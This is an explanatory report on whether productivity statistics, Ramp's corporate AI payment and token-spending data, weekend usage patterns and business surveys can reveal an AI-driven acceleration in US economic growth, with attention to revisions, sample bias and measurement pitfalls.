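# Can Short-Run Economic Data Reveal an AI-Driven Acceleration in Growth?

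## What an acceleration is and which figures could show it

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces, after removing price changes. Much of it comes from people producing more in each hour they work. In the United States, output per hour has grown slowly, by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the August edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Now and then a new technology has sped up that growth. Syverson (2026) gives the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer as examples of what economists call general purpose technologies, which are used in all kinds of production, and considers AI plausibly the newest.

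Since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, economists, AI researchers and investors have searched monthly and quarterly statistics for signs that AI has begun to speed up growth. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official budget projections for the US Congress, included an assumed AI productivity gain in its baseline for the first time. Such gains are supposed to offset the drag on growth from trade and immigration restrictions. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that these restrictions will cost far more than claimed if the gains do not arrive.

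### Three claims in one

People who say that AI is speeding up growth may mean that growth has become faster, that AI is the cause, or that the change is the start of a process that will keep compounding. Good evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

Whether growth has accelerated depends on which periods are compared. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives average yearly growth in output per hour of 2.7% for 2000–07, 1.5% for 2007–19 and 2.2% for 2019–25. Growth since 2019 has therefore been clearly faster than in the 2010s but slower than in the early 2000s. The usual baseline is 2007–19, the last complete business cycle, when growth was weak.

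A pickup in growth can be real and owe little to AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, holds roughly this view. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai Furman's estimate that US output per hour has grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total. Six and a half years of growth at 2.1% rather than 1.5% leave output per hour about 4% higher, so on these numbers AI accounts for perhaps an eighth of the gain. Average output per hour can also rise because some people stop working. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, argues that tighter immigration policy had this effect by removing many workers from low-productivity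 sectors such as farming and construction. AI could also already be adding to growth while trade restrictions reduce it, which would make total growth look flat.

Compounding is harder to define. Suppose a tool saves every office worker an hour a week. Output per hour grows faster while the tool spreads, then growth returns to its old rate, with output permanently higher. For growth to stay high or keep rising, each gain has to help produce the next. Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe how this can happen in a range of standard growth models in *AI and explosive growth redux*, written for the research group Epoch AI. An economy can make more AI chips faster than it can add people. If chips can do the work of people, the economy can spend extra output on more chips, which enlarge the workforce and raise output again.

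The main objection is that the work AI cannot do holds back the rest, which economists call a Baumol effect. A company that uses AI to write its software still has to wait for permits, builders and customers. In a talk for the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones discussed whether growth could accelerate over the next two decades or whether bottlenecks sharply limit that possibility. Both paths can begin with the same rise in growth, so a year or two of faster growth cannot show which one the economy is on.

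### The basic measures

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. BLS calculates it by dividing an index of output by an index of hours. In the second quarter of 2026 these were 127.1 and 105.9 (2017 = 100), giving a productivity index of 120.0, so output per hour was 20% higher than in 2017. The headline series covers nonfarm businesses, about 76% of GDP. It excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households, so an AI tool that halved the paperwork in every public school would not directly affect it.

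Growth in labor productivity has three sources, and for 2025 BLS split it like this (the parts miss the total by a tenth because of rounding):

labor productivity 2.2% ≈ total factor productivity 0.8 + capital deepening 0.9 + labor composition 0.4

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. In 2025 output grew 2.6%, combined inputs grew 1.7%, and TFP grew 0.8% (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Because TFP growth is a residual, it includes the effects of new technology, better management, economies of scale, and the movement of workers and money toward better firms.

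Capital deepening is a rise in equipment, software and structures per hour worked. Capital grew 2.7% in 2025 and hours grew 0.4%, so capital per hour rose 2.3%. Multiplying that by capital's share of costs, roughly two fifths, gives the 0.9 point. The labor composition term covers changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce.

AI can raise productivity through either TFP or capital deepening. If the same staff with the same computers get more done, TFP rises. If a firm buys servers and software licenses and its staff get more done as a result, much of the gain counts as capital deepening, because statisticians treat computers and software as capital. Sceptics tend to look at TFP, since gains from capital deepening cost money and fade when the spending stops. TFP is a fair test of whether AI raises output without extra investment, but a poor test for explosive growth. The model behind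 Potlogea and Ho's results has no TFP growth and still produces growth above 20% a year, because its AI workforce is capital that the economy builds.

Another weakness of TFP as a measure of technology is that it rises when a factory runs the same machines ten hours a day instead of eight. Economists therefore make a utilization adjustment, which removes output gained by working existing people and machines harder. The economist Ernie Tedeschi suspects that heavier use of existing resources explains the recent rise in productivity. Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) reports his examples of existing factories running longer, server racks already paid for being used more fully, and existing hotel rooms taking more guests.

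Quarterly growth usually appears as an annualized rate, the yearly growth that would result if one quarter's change went on for four quarters. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, gives the formula:

annualized rate = ((this quarter ÷ last quarter)⁴ − 1) × 100

In the third quarter of 2025 the productivity index rose 1.3%, from 117.4 to 118.9, which is 5.2% at an annual rate. Annualizing makes quarters easy to compare with years, but it also magnifies errors. If the level of output is off by a quarter of a percent, the annualized growth rate is off by about one percentage point.

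The trend is the lasting rate of growth, and noise is everything temporary around it, including measurement errors. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) describes a trend that stays fairly stable for long stretches and then moves to a new level, while the quarterly figures fluctuate. In the August figures, productivity grew at annualized rates of −0.9%, 4.2%, 5.2%, 1.6%, 0.8% and 1.4% from the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The next quarter's rate was 3.6%, while economists polled by Reuters had forecast 2.8%, according to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1%, equal to the average since 1947.

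A data vintage is a statistic as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. In March 2026 the preliminary edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported growth of 2.8% for the fourth quarter of 2025. By August the figure for that quarter was 1.6%, so any claim of an AI boom based on the 2.8% figure relied on an estimate that has since been revised down.

### Three sizes of acceleration

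Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so much that "acceleration" means little without a size. At the low end, economists at the Canadian bank BMO report that most mainstream private-sector estimates put generative AI's effect on labor productivity at 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist whom Potlogea and Ho treat as the standard sceptic, expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years, or a little under 0.2 percentage points a year.

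Furman forecasts a medium-sized acceleration, with labor productivity growth rising from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. This would be similar to the pickup that computers and the internet helped bring about in the late 1990s. Furman contrasts it with the 10% a year that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

Potlogea and Ho set the strict threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year for the world economy. Their model reaches it once AI can do between 50% and 70% of economically useful tasks. With extra frictions added, when 40% of tasks are automated the model still predicts 12% growth, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's dates, and call its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

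The table starts output at 100 and holds hours worked constant, so output and output per hour grow at the same rate.

| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (no acceleration) | 101.5 | 104.6 | 116.1 |
| 1.7% (two tenths of a point more) | 101.7 | 105.2 | 118.4 |
| 2.5% (one point more) | 102.5 | 107.7 | 128.0 |
| 10% | 110.0 | 133.1 | 259.4 |
| 30% | 130.0 | 219.7 | 1,378.6 |

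An extra 0.2 percentage point of annual growth makes output 0.2% higher after a year and 2% higher after ten. That is a lot of money in an economy the size of America's, but it is very hard to detect in quarterly data. BEA (2026) found that its estimate of a quarter's annualized GDP growth moves by 0.52 point on average between the first publication and the third, two months later. An extra full point of annual growth leaves output 10% higher after a decade, which matters greatly for wages and public debt, yet it is only about the size of an ordinary revision to one quarter's productivity growth. BLS's methods handbook page *Office of Productivity and Technology* reports that the second revised figure lands between 1.0 point below and 1.3 points above the preliminary one about 80% of the time.

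Growth of 10% a year would mean output rising 2.4% every quarter, and growth of 30% would mean 6.8%. Ordinary data revisions could not obscure either for long. The table makes an acceleration look easier to detect than it would be, because it assumes the new rate begins on the first day. A real acceleration would probably build up, and the early quarters of a 10% world might look just like those of a 2.5% world. The economics blog Money and Banking concludes that evidence showing which AI scenario we are in is years away. It adds that the larger AI's eventual effect, the less central banks can trust their usual estimates of the economy's potential in the meantime.

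### From a capable model to a growth rate

Several things have to happen before an AI model that can do a useful task raises national growth. Firms have to buy access to it, and their staff have to use it. That use has to save time or improve the work. Firms then have to use the saved time to produce more, or produce the same amount in fewer hours. Enough firms have to do this to move the national total. For the growth rate to stay higher, the gain has to get bigger every year.

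People tend to forget that last condition. If AI saves workers 1% of their hours this year and still saves 1% next year, it adds about a percentage point to growth this year and nothing next year. AI use can therefore be high and steady without adding to growth.

The chain can break at any step. Firms pay for subscriptions that few employees open, and employees use free tools that no payment record captures. Saved minutes may turn into longer breaks. The step from use to a firm's output looks especially weak so far. In the Yicai interview, Furman divides companies into three groups. He says most have not adopted AI at any scale. Others have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have nothing to sell from it yet. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a great deal. Furman expects the rest to follow, in what economists call a J-curve, a dip before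 a rise. If that is right, heavy adoption could lower measured productivity for a while, and a weak quarter would not be evidence against AI.

Each step has its own data, and the data arrive at very different speeds.

| Step | What observes it | How often | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores and timed tests of AI models | With each new model | Days to weeks |
| Purchase | Records of business payments | Monthly | Weeks |
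| Use | Surveys of firms and workers | Every two weeks to once a year | Weeks to months |
| Time saved | Workers' own estimates; experiments that time a task | Irregularly | Months or more |
| Firm output | Company accounts; industry productivity statistics | Quarterly; yearly | Weeks; months |
| National output | GDP; output per hour | Quarterly | 30 days; about 40 days, then revisions |
| Growth rate | TFP; estimates of the trend | Yearly; at each new data release | 11 weeks; possibly years before the answer is clear |

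The payment records include the Ramp AI Index, which uses data from customers of a US corporate card company. Surveys provide information that payment records lack. In a podcast, Brookings (2026) discusses a survey of people in the United States and Europe about how and why firms and workers use AI. Economists then use a simple formula to convert reported time savings into estimates of growth, and the results depend heavily on the formula's assumptions.

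The official statistics are published last and have the least detail on AI. BLS published TFP for 2025 on March 19, 2026, but that first estimate divides capital into only 6 types, compared with 90 for earlier years. Detailed figures on computers and software stopped at 2024, so measuring how much those assets contributed to capital deepening in 2025 had to wait for a later release.

AI can raise GDP even if nobody saves an hour by using it, because building data centers counts as investment, which is part of GDP. BMO's economists put planned capital spending by six large US technology companies at more than $800 billion for 2026, and Furman told Yicai that AI still mainly affects demand in the American economy, pushing up prices and employment, although its effect on supply may be growing. Strong GDP growth in a year of heavy construction is therefore weak evidence that AI has made anyone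 more productive. Output per hour is a better guide because it also counts the builders' hours, but it can rise just because firms own more equipment. Economists therefore look at GDP, labor productivity and TFP together, and some bypass the official accounts and use indicators drawn from growth theory, such as those in a tracker kept at Stanford.

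## Business payment data

Payment records are among the fastest evidence on whether firms are buying AI. Ramp, a US company that issues corporate cards and sells software for paying bills and controlling expenses, published October figures on November 11 in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Since spring 2025 its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, has used its customers' payments to produce the Ramp AI Index, a monthly estimate of how many American businesses pay for AI. By October 2026 the St. Louis Fed carried Ramp's data in FRED, its public database, as Kharazian announced in Ramp's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*.

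Ramp (2025) argued in the note that launched the index that if AI is going to drive economic growth, adoption will be the first leading indicator. That is reasonable, but an early indicator is useful only if it is usually right, and several apparent turning points in Ramp's figures disappeared within months.

### From a receipt to an adoption rate

The index is built from payments that firms make through Ramp, either when an employee uses a Ramp card or when the accounts department pays an invoice by bank transfer through Ramp's software. Someone uploads the receipt or bill, and Ramp's models extract the text of each line, so Ramp can tell what the firm bought as well as whom it paid. Invoices make up most of the money, according to Ramp's guide to its data, so the index includes both large contracts and small card subscriptions.

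Ramp then uses the merchant's name and the line items to decide whether the purchase was for AI. A payment to Anthropic is easy to classify, but AI included in a larger bill is harder. The news story *Corporate AI adoption may be leveling off according to Ramp data* (2025) points out that the index probably misses AI spending that firms book under other cost centers.

Ramp (2026) counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which it paid for an AI product or service, and the adoption rate is the share of firms that did. The amount does not matter, so a dental office with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a software company that spends millions. Read literally, this definition also counts a firm that pays for a whole year in January as an adopter in January but not in February.

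Ramp assigns each firm to a sector using a model that predicts its standard industry classification code, and to a size group using its own and outside data on revenue and headcount. Errors in these assignments would distort comparisons between groups, such as retail and construction, but would not change the overall rate.

The same project also produces figures on AI spending per employee and on tokens. Spending per employee is a firm's AI payments in a month divided by its headcount, and Ramp calculates it only for firms that pay for AI. It covers subscriptions, coding agents, tokens bought directly from AI companies, and rented AI chips. Card payments do not show how many tokens were bought, so the figures on the number and price of tokens come from customers of Ramp's Token Spend Management product, which imports usage and billing records from the AI companies. Ramp warns that this group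 is not representative of all AI spending on its platform, though it finds the results directionally similar. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, Kharazian described the group as leaning a little more towards technology firms than the main index does.

Payment data omit some AI use. Free chatbots leave no business transaction, and neither do the personal accounts that employees use for work. Use of Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini is also hard to measure because they often come bundled with other software, as Kharazian discussed on PodRocket's *The New Year Reality Check*. True use is therefore higher than the index. These gaps can also distort changes in the index. If an employer replaces its staff's personal accounts with a company subscription, measured adoption rises even if nobody uses AI more. The same can happen when a software vendor starts charging for an AI feature that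 used to be free. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026) found that 14% of traditional software vendors had billed for an AI feature in the past year, up from 8% a year earlier.

Ramp changed the index in June 2026. Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", so the index would focus on how intensively they use it, as measured by spending per employee and the split between subscriptions, coding agents and tokens. Ramp also changed how it tracks vendors to capture more of what companies pay OpenAI and Anthropic.

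Figures from before and after that change in tracking are not comparable. In April, Ramp (2026) reported that 35.2% of firms paid OpenAI in March. The June edition put the share at 39.5% and described it as essentially flat. According to the summer report, the share fell by 1.4 points between January and July to 39.7%, which implies about 41% in January. The apparent four-point gain in the spring therefore almost certainly came from the new method counting customers that the old one had missed. Some of the rise in overall adoption between the spring and summer reports may have the same cause.

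### Who is in the sample and who publishes it

The sample has grown from 30,000 firms in spring 2025 to more than 70,000 in June 2026 and more than 85,000 by early November. Software startups make up less than 10% of Ramp's active customers. The largest groups are professional services, health care, software, manufacturing, construction and finance. Ramp accepts that its customers are larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than the average American firm. Kharazian sees this almost as an advantage, on the theory that other businesses will eventually follow them, but the index provides no way to test that forecast.

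The tilt in Ramp's data affects its adoption figure a good deal. In September 2026 adoption was 79.9% in the information sector and 73.7% in finance and insurance, against 43.2% in construction and 33.0% in hotels and restaurants. Adoption was 65.7% among firms with at least 100 employees and 50.0% among those with fewer than 25. Since most US firms are small, weighting Ramp's data to match the country would give a figure closer to 50% than to the published 55.9%. The Census Bureau survey estimate used for comparison in the summer report was much lower, at 21.6%.

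New customers can also change the rate when no firm has changed its behavior. Suppose 55.9% of 70,000 firms pay for AI, and then 15,000 more firms join, 50% of which pay for AI. The rate for all 85,000 is 54.9%, one point lower. Spread over five months, this lowers the monthly change by 0.2 points, in a series that recently rose between 0.4 and 1.0 points a month. Random sampling error matters less because the standard error of the rate is under 0.2 points with 85,000 firms.

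Ramp has commercial interests on both sides of the question. *Ramp raises $750M Series F at $44 billion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had expanded into managing customers' token spending, a product that sells better when companies worry about their AI bills. But its investors want AI companies to do well. Coatue, ICONIQ, GIC, Founders Fund and several others also took part in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Those investors' interests would not explain the bad news for AI companies that Ramp published in the autumn of 2026. Ramp does not sell its data, and researchers can download the results by sector and size and reweight them, but outsiders cannot check how it classified a particular payment.

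### Turning points that went away

Because Ramp re-estimates past months, a figure for adoption means little without the edition it comes from.

| Month | Share of firms paying for AI | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 35% | April 2026 |
| May 2025 | 41% | June 2025 |
| September 2025 | 43.8% | October 2026 |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | April 2026 |
| July 2026 | 55.7% | Summer 2026 |
| July 2026 | 54.9% | October 2026 |
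| September 2026 | 55.9% | October 2026 |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | November 2026 |

AI adoption stalled at 41% in May 2025 before rising again. Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *Real time spend trends from 40000 US businesses* that it had plateaued after hypergrowth, which raised questions about future funding for AI. A news story attributed the plateau to businesses learning the limits of the technology. It cited the payments company Klarna, which had to rehire customer service workers, and an S&P Global finding that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their AI pilot projects. Those facts may all have been true, but they did not mean that adoption had stopped growing for good.

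Kharazian was quoting an adoption rate of 45% by early September, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Ramp economist Ara Kharazian* (2025). The rate then fell, but the size of the fall is hard to state because the 45% is a rounded number from the old series and the 43.8% in the table comes from the re-estimated one. Despite the fall, Kharazian concluded in Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) that a bubble was not yet showing up in Ramp's data, citing growth in the average AI contract from about $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025. Adoption passed 50% six months later.

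The latest candidate for a turning point is the autumn of 2026. With adoption at 55.9%, Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that it felt like the top of the S-curve, where a technology's spread flattens because most of the likely customers already have it. This came four months after the claim that the share was approaching 100%. Adoption had risen 12.1 points over the year to September, or about one point a month. It rose 0.4 points in August, 0.6 in September and 1.0 in October, back at the average. Kharazian may still be right, since growth from new customers has to end at some point. But the monthly gains that prompted the remark fell short of the average by about as much as the 0.8 points Ramp later cut from its July estimate.

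Revisions to earlier estimates can hide an increase. Ramp first reported that 43.8% of firms paid Anthropic in August, and its first figure for September was also 43.8%. These initial figures show no change, but Ramp reported a gain of a quarter of a percentage point because it had lowered its August estimate.

The share of firms paying for AI is badly suited to detecting an acceleration in growth. It cannot go above 100%, and it stays the same if every paying firm uses ten times as much AI. Adoption could therefore slow both when a boom is fading and in the early stages of explosive growth, and distinguishing the two requires data on how much AI the adopters use.

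### The spending slowdown of 2026

In Ramp's *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI* (April 2026), the economist Kharazian mocked forecasters who had said that AI spending would level off as tokens became cheap, and reported that average monthly token spending on Ramp had instead grown 13-fold. By August, Kharazian had begun a series of posts called "Cracks in the AI Thesis".

Token spending rose 42% in July from the month before, but only about 1.5% over August and September combined, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In October it rose 1.65%. But Ramp's dashboard also showed an 8.9% increase between late September and late October, which some coverage described as a new acceleration.

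The two October figures are consistent because they cover different periods. The 1.65% figure compares all of October with all of September, while the 8.9% figure compares the week ending October 23 with the week ending September 25. A dip late in one month is enough to produce the difference. For example, if weekly spending were 105, 103, 100 and 98 in September and 100, 102, 104 and 106.7 in October, October's total would be 1.65% higher than September's, but its last week would be 8.9% higher than September's last week.

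Weekly figures for individual companies are also very unstable. Between the same two weeks, Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Since total spending rose 8.9%, spending on Anthropic grew about 28% and spending on OpenAI fell about 14%. For October as a whole, Ramp reported Anthropic up 0.5% and OpenAI up 2.1%. The monthly figures deserve more weight, and they show three quiet months in a row.

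In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Kharazian allowed that the fall in AI spending might be seasonal, since many engineers take August off and spending had also dipped around November and December. A month later Kharazian rejected this explanation because token volumes had kept growing. People were using more AI but paying less per token.

### Price times volume

Spending is a price multiplied by a quantity:

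token spending = average price per token × number of tokens

Ramp's average price per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. It fell another 21% over the month before the November edition. After a 21% price drop, a firm that spends the same as before is buying 1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27 times as many tokens. The table shows the token growth implied by various changes in spending.

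| Change in spending over the month | Change in number of tokens, if the price falls 21% |
|---|---|
| −21% | 0% |
| 0% | +27% |
| +1.65% (October) | +29% |
| +8.9% (late September to late October) | +38% |

Ramp measured volume growth of 37.1% between the two single weeks, very close to the 38% in the last row. So the arithmetic holds up, and flat spending went with use that was growing by more than a quarter in a month. At that pace for a year, the number of tokens would rise 17-fold while the bill stayed the same. (Ramp also lists a combined price for OpenAI and Anthropic, which fell 26.8% between those weeks. Its own spending and volume figures for the two companies imply about 21%.)

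Token counts are also hard to interpret, because the average price per token can fall without any price cut if customers move to cheaper models. Suppose a firm buys half its tokens from a top model at $1 per million and half from a basic one at 20 cents, for an average of 60 cents. If it shifts to 35% and 65%, the average drops 20%, to 48 cents. Businesses did tell Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their staff, and the share of tokens going to top models fell from 53% to 45% during the late summer. Price cuts also lowered the average. In September OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for software developers, and Anthropic cut its prices significantly.

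The other problem is that an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, rereads its earlier work at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After ten steps the agent has read 55,000 tokens, and after twenty, 210,000, so twice the work takes nearly four times the tokens. AI companies charge much less for this repeated text, which they call cached tokens. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, cached tokens make up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models.

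The number of tokens probably overstates growth in useful work, and spending probably understates it, though even that is uncertain because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same job. For economic growth, the amount of help firms get from AI matters more than what they spend on it, because a firm that gets the same help for half the money is no less productive. Spending matters mainly to the AI companies and to whoever paid for their data centers. In October, Kharazian argued on Twitter with the technology investor Gavin Baker about what declining spending on models could mean for investments in AI infrastructure.

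### Did the Jevons paradox break?

Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, went further, saying on a November 18 podcast that the "Jevons paradox broke" over the previous two months, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper power would create so many new uses. Investors in AI have relied on the same idea, expecting each price cut to increase use enough to raise total spending.

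When prices fall by 21%, volume must grow by more than 27% for the paradox to hold. In the October figures it grew by about 29%, so total spending still rose slightly, and "broke" is too strong a word. Use went from growing much faster than prices fell to growing about as fast.

A better argument for Glyman's side is that the Jevons paradox is about how buyers respond to a price, while monthly totals also include growth that would have happened anyway, from new customers and better models. If spending would have grown 10% in October without the price cuts, then the cuts reduced it. But buyers need time to respond. A company that learns in September that tokens are cheaper may take until spring to build something that uses them, and two or three months of data cannot capture that response. Glyman allowed that the break might not be permanent and suggested that new families of models could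 reverse it.

Glyman argues that a job requiring an IQ of 120 gains a lot when models improve from 70 to 115, but much less when they improve from 120 to 150. Accounting might be such a job. Kharazian had found something similar in the data for Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model on the market when it appeared. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's flagship, and made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. If many tasks benefit little from intelligence above a certain level, better models will add less to output than their test scores suggest, because something else limits the remaining work. This resembles the Baumol effect from a buyer's perspective.

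The evidence from outside Ramp is mixed. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, compares an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 4.7-fold rise in spending on Ramp's panel with a 13.6-fold rise in Anthropic's sales, taken from its stock market filing. If the periods are comparable, Anthropic's sales grew much faster than its typical Ramp customer's bill, and the panel may be missing some of the biggest buyers. The slowdown may also already be over. Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that in the week ending November 15 token spending was 12% higher than a month earlier and volume 27% higher, though this again compares single weeks.

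### The top 1% of firms

The top 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of all Ramp businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If they cut that spending by 10%, the total would fall by 8%, and the other firms together would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. The 42% jump in July could have happened with no change at 99% of firms if the top 1% had spent just over 50% more.

About 47,500 firms in the sample pay for AI, so 1% of them is only about 475. Kharazian describes these as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Because they are alike, changes in their spending are unlikely to cancel out, as they would among unrelated businesses. If venture funding fell sharply, most of them would cut their AI budgets at the same time, and Ramp's total would drop sharply even if AI were becoming more useful everywhere else.

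The small group also makes the estimates unstable. Ramp's figure for the top 1% is the median within the group, in dollars per employee per month. It shows a fall in August, but the size of the fall depends on the edition:

| Figures used | July | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month as first published | $7,400 | $7,205 | −2.6% |
| September edition | $7,976 | $7,205 | −9.7% |
| October edition | $9,873 | $8,568 | −13.2% |

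Ramp first raised the July figure because more July transactions had come in, then raised it again because it had added new AI vendors. Its estimate for July rose by a third between August and October. The monthly figure then recovered to $9,568 in September and about $10,200 in October, a new record.

This number is also hard to compare with total spending because Ramp ranks these firms by spending per employee. A three-person startup that spends $30,000 a month ranks above a company with 10,000 employees that spends $20 million. The firms that spend the most per employee may therefore not account for most of the dollars.

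AI spending has grown more slowly but more steadily below the top spenders. The median firm that pays for AI spent $11.95 per employee in July, as first published, and $16.32 in October, both tiny sums compared with wages. The median is the more relevant number for detecting an acceleration in national productivity, because large gains at a few hundred companies add little to an economy with millions of them.

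Ramp's new breakdown by department also suggests that spending is concentrated in a narrow range of work. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October. Customer support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, which may be the start of a spread beyond software or partly a quirk of a new dataset. One reader of the November post pointed out that some of the top 1% may resell AI inside their own products. A company that sells an AI assistant to thousands of clinics buys all the tokens itself, so Ramp would record one enormous spender instead of thousands of users. What the concentration means depends heavily on how much of the 80% is resold this way. The research firm YipitData estimated a lower concentration at Anthropic, where the top 1% of customers provided 46% of revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier.

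### AI on Sundays

Spending totals do not show whether a business is paying for an employee's chatbot or for an AI agent that works without supervision. This matters for growth because the scenarios with explosive growth depend on AI adding to the workforce rather than helping the existing one. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tried to detect autonomous agents from weekend token use. Agents can keep working at the weekend, when most people rest. If they did a growing share of the work on their own, token use would be more even across the week than other business activity, and the weekend's share would be rising.

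They found instead that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. If use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions was 6.5%. Kharazian and Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours, and that the "software factories" some in the technology sector describe have not appeared in Ramp's data.

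Much depends on the comparison with card payments. Suppose some token use runs around the clock, so that 14.3% of it falls on Sunday, and the rest follows people's working hours. The split between the two that matches the data then depends on how much people use AI on Sundays.

| Assumed Sunday share of human-led use | Around-the-clock share, late 2025 | Around-the-clock share, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
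| 6.5%, the same as card payments | 42% | about 0% |
| 5% | 52% | 14% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |

Cards also pay for restaurant meals, travel and automatic renewals, which continue at weekends, so office work may well have a lower Sunday share than 6.5%. In that case, the 2026 figures could include a fair amount of autonomous use. But under every assumption in the table, autonomous use lost a large part of its share within a year, which is odd because companies were adopting agents that year.

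More likely, the 2025 figures differed for other reasons. Early heavy users included many startups, and Kharazian had found signs in 2025 that San Francisco companies were working on Saturdays. If more conventional firms joined the token sample later, the weekend share would fall even if nobody changed their habits. The last quarter also includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, when offices close on weekdays, which raises Sunday's share.

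The drop from 9.8% is therefore weaker evidence than the low level in mid-2026. Sunday's use can also grow while its share falls. If weekly use grew tenfold over the period, Sunday's use still grew more than sixfold.

Readers of the note raised two further objections. The first is that work itself arrives on weekdays. An agent that closed every customer complaint with no human involved would still use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday, because that is when customers complain. The second is that companies give agents autonomy slowly. The commenter cited AT&T, which runs nearly 500 automated workflows. All of them began under human oversight, and each gets more freedom only once its accuracy is well above 90%. The number of agents could therefore grow quickly for a long time before the weekend pattern changed.

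OpenRouter's data can be consistent with Ramp's weekday pattern, even though agents on its platform used a seven-day average of 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 and humans 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenRouter identifies agents by patterns such as how often a program calls other tools and how long it waits between requests. An agent that a developer starts on Tuesday morning and checks after lunch would meet this definition and also fit the weekday pattern. Most of those tokens are also cached text, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the work agents do.

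The test is good evidence against the claim that large numbers of agents at these firms already work unsupervised through the weekend. It provides little evidence for or against a smaller acceleration, because an engineer who supervises five agents during working hours can be far more productive than before. As one commenter suggested, separating supervised from autonomous work would require records of who started each session and who acted on the result. Billing data do not contain these records.

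## Surveys of AI adoption and use

Payment records miss the free chatbots and personal accounts that many people use at work, so researchers need surveys to measure that use and the time AI saves. Four recurring American surveys produced estimates of AI adoption ranging from about 10% to 45% in the second half of 2025. Several of these estimates stalled or fell that autumn, which commentators interpreted as a plateau. Survey methods account for most of the spread and probably most of the apparent plateau.

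### The four surveys

The largest of these surveys is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses, splits it into six groups, and contacts one group of about 200,000 every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Answering is voluntary. A Federal Reserve Board note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), put the average at about 20,000 responses per round at the end of 2025, so roughly nine in ten businesses did not reply. The Bureau corrects for the state, sector and size of the firms that do not reply, but it cannot correct for their interest in AI. If firms that use AI are more likely to answer, the estimate of AI use is too high.

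From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed that phrase to "in any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick and four co-authors, St. Louis Fed, 2026) shows that the measured rate then rose from about 10% to 17%. Actual use is unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks. A government shutdown had also stopped data collection from October 6 to November 16, so a gap separates the old series from the new one, and the two cannot be joined.

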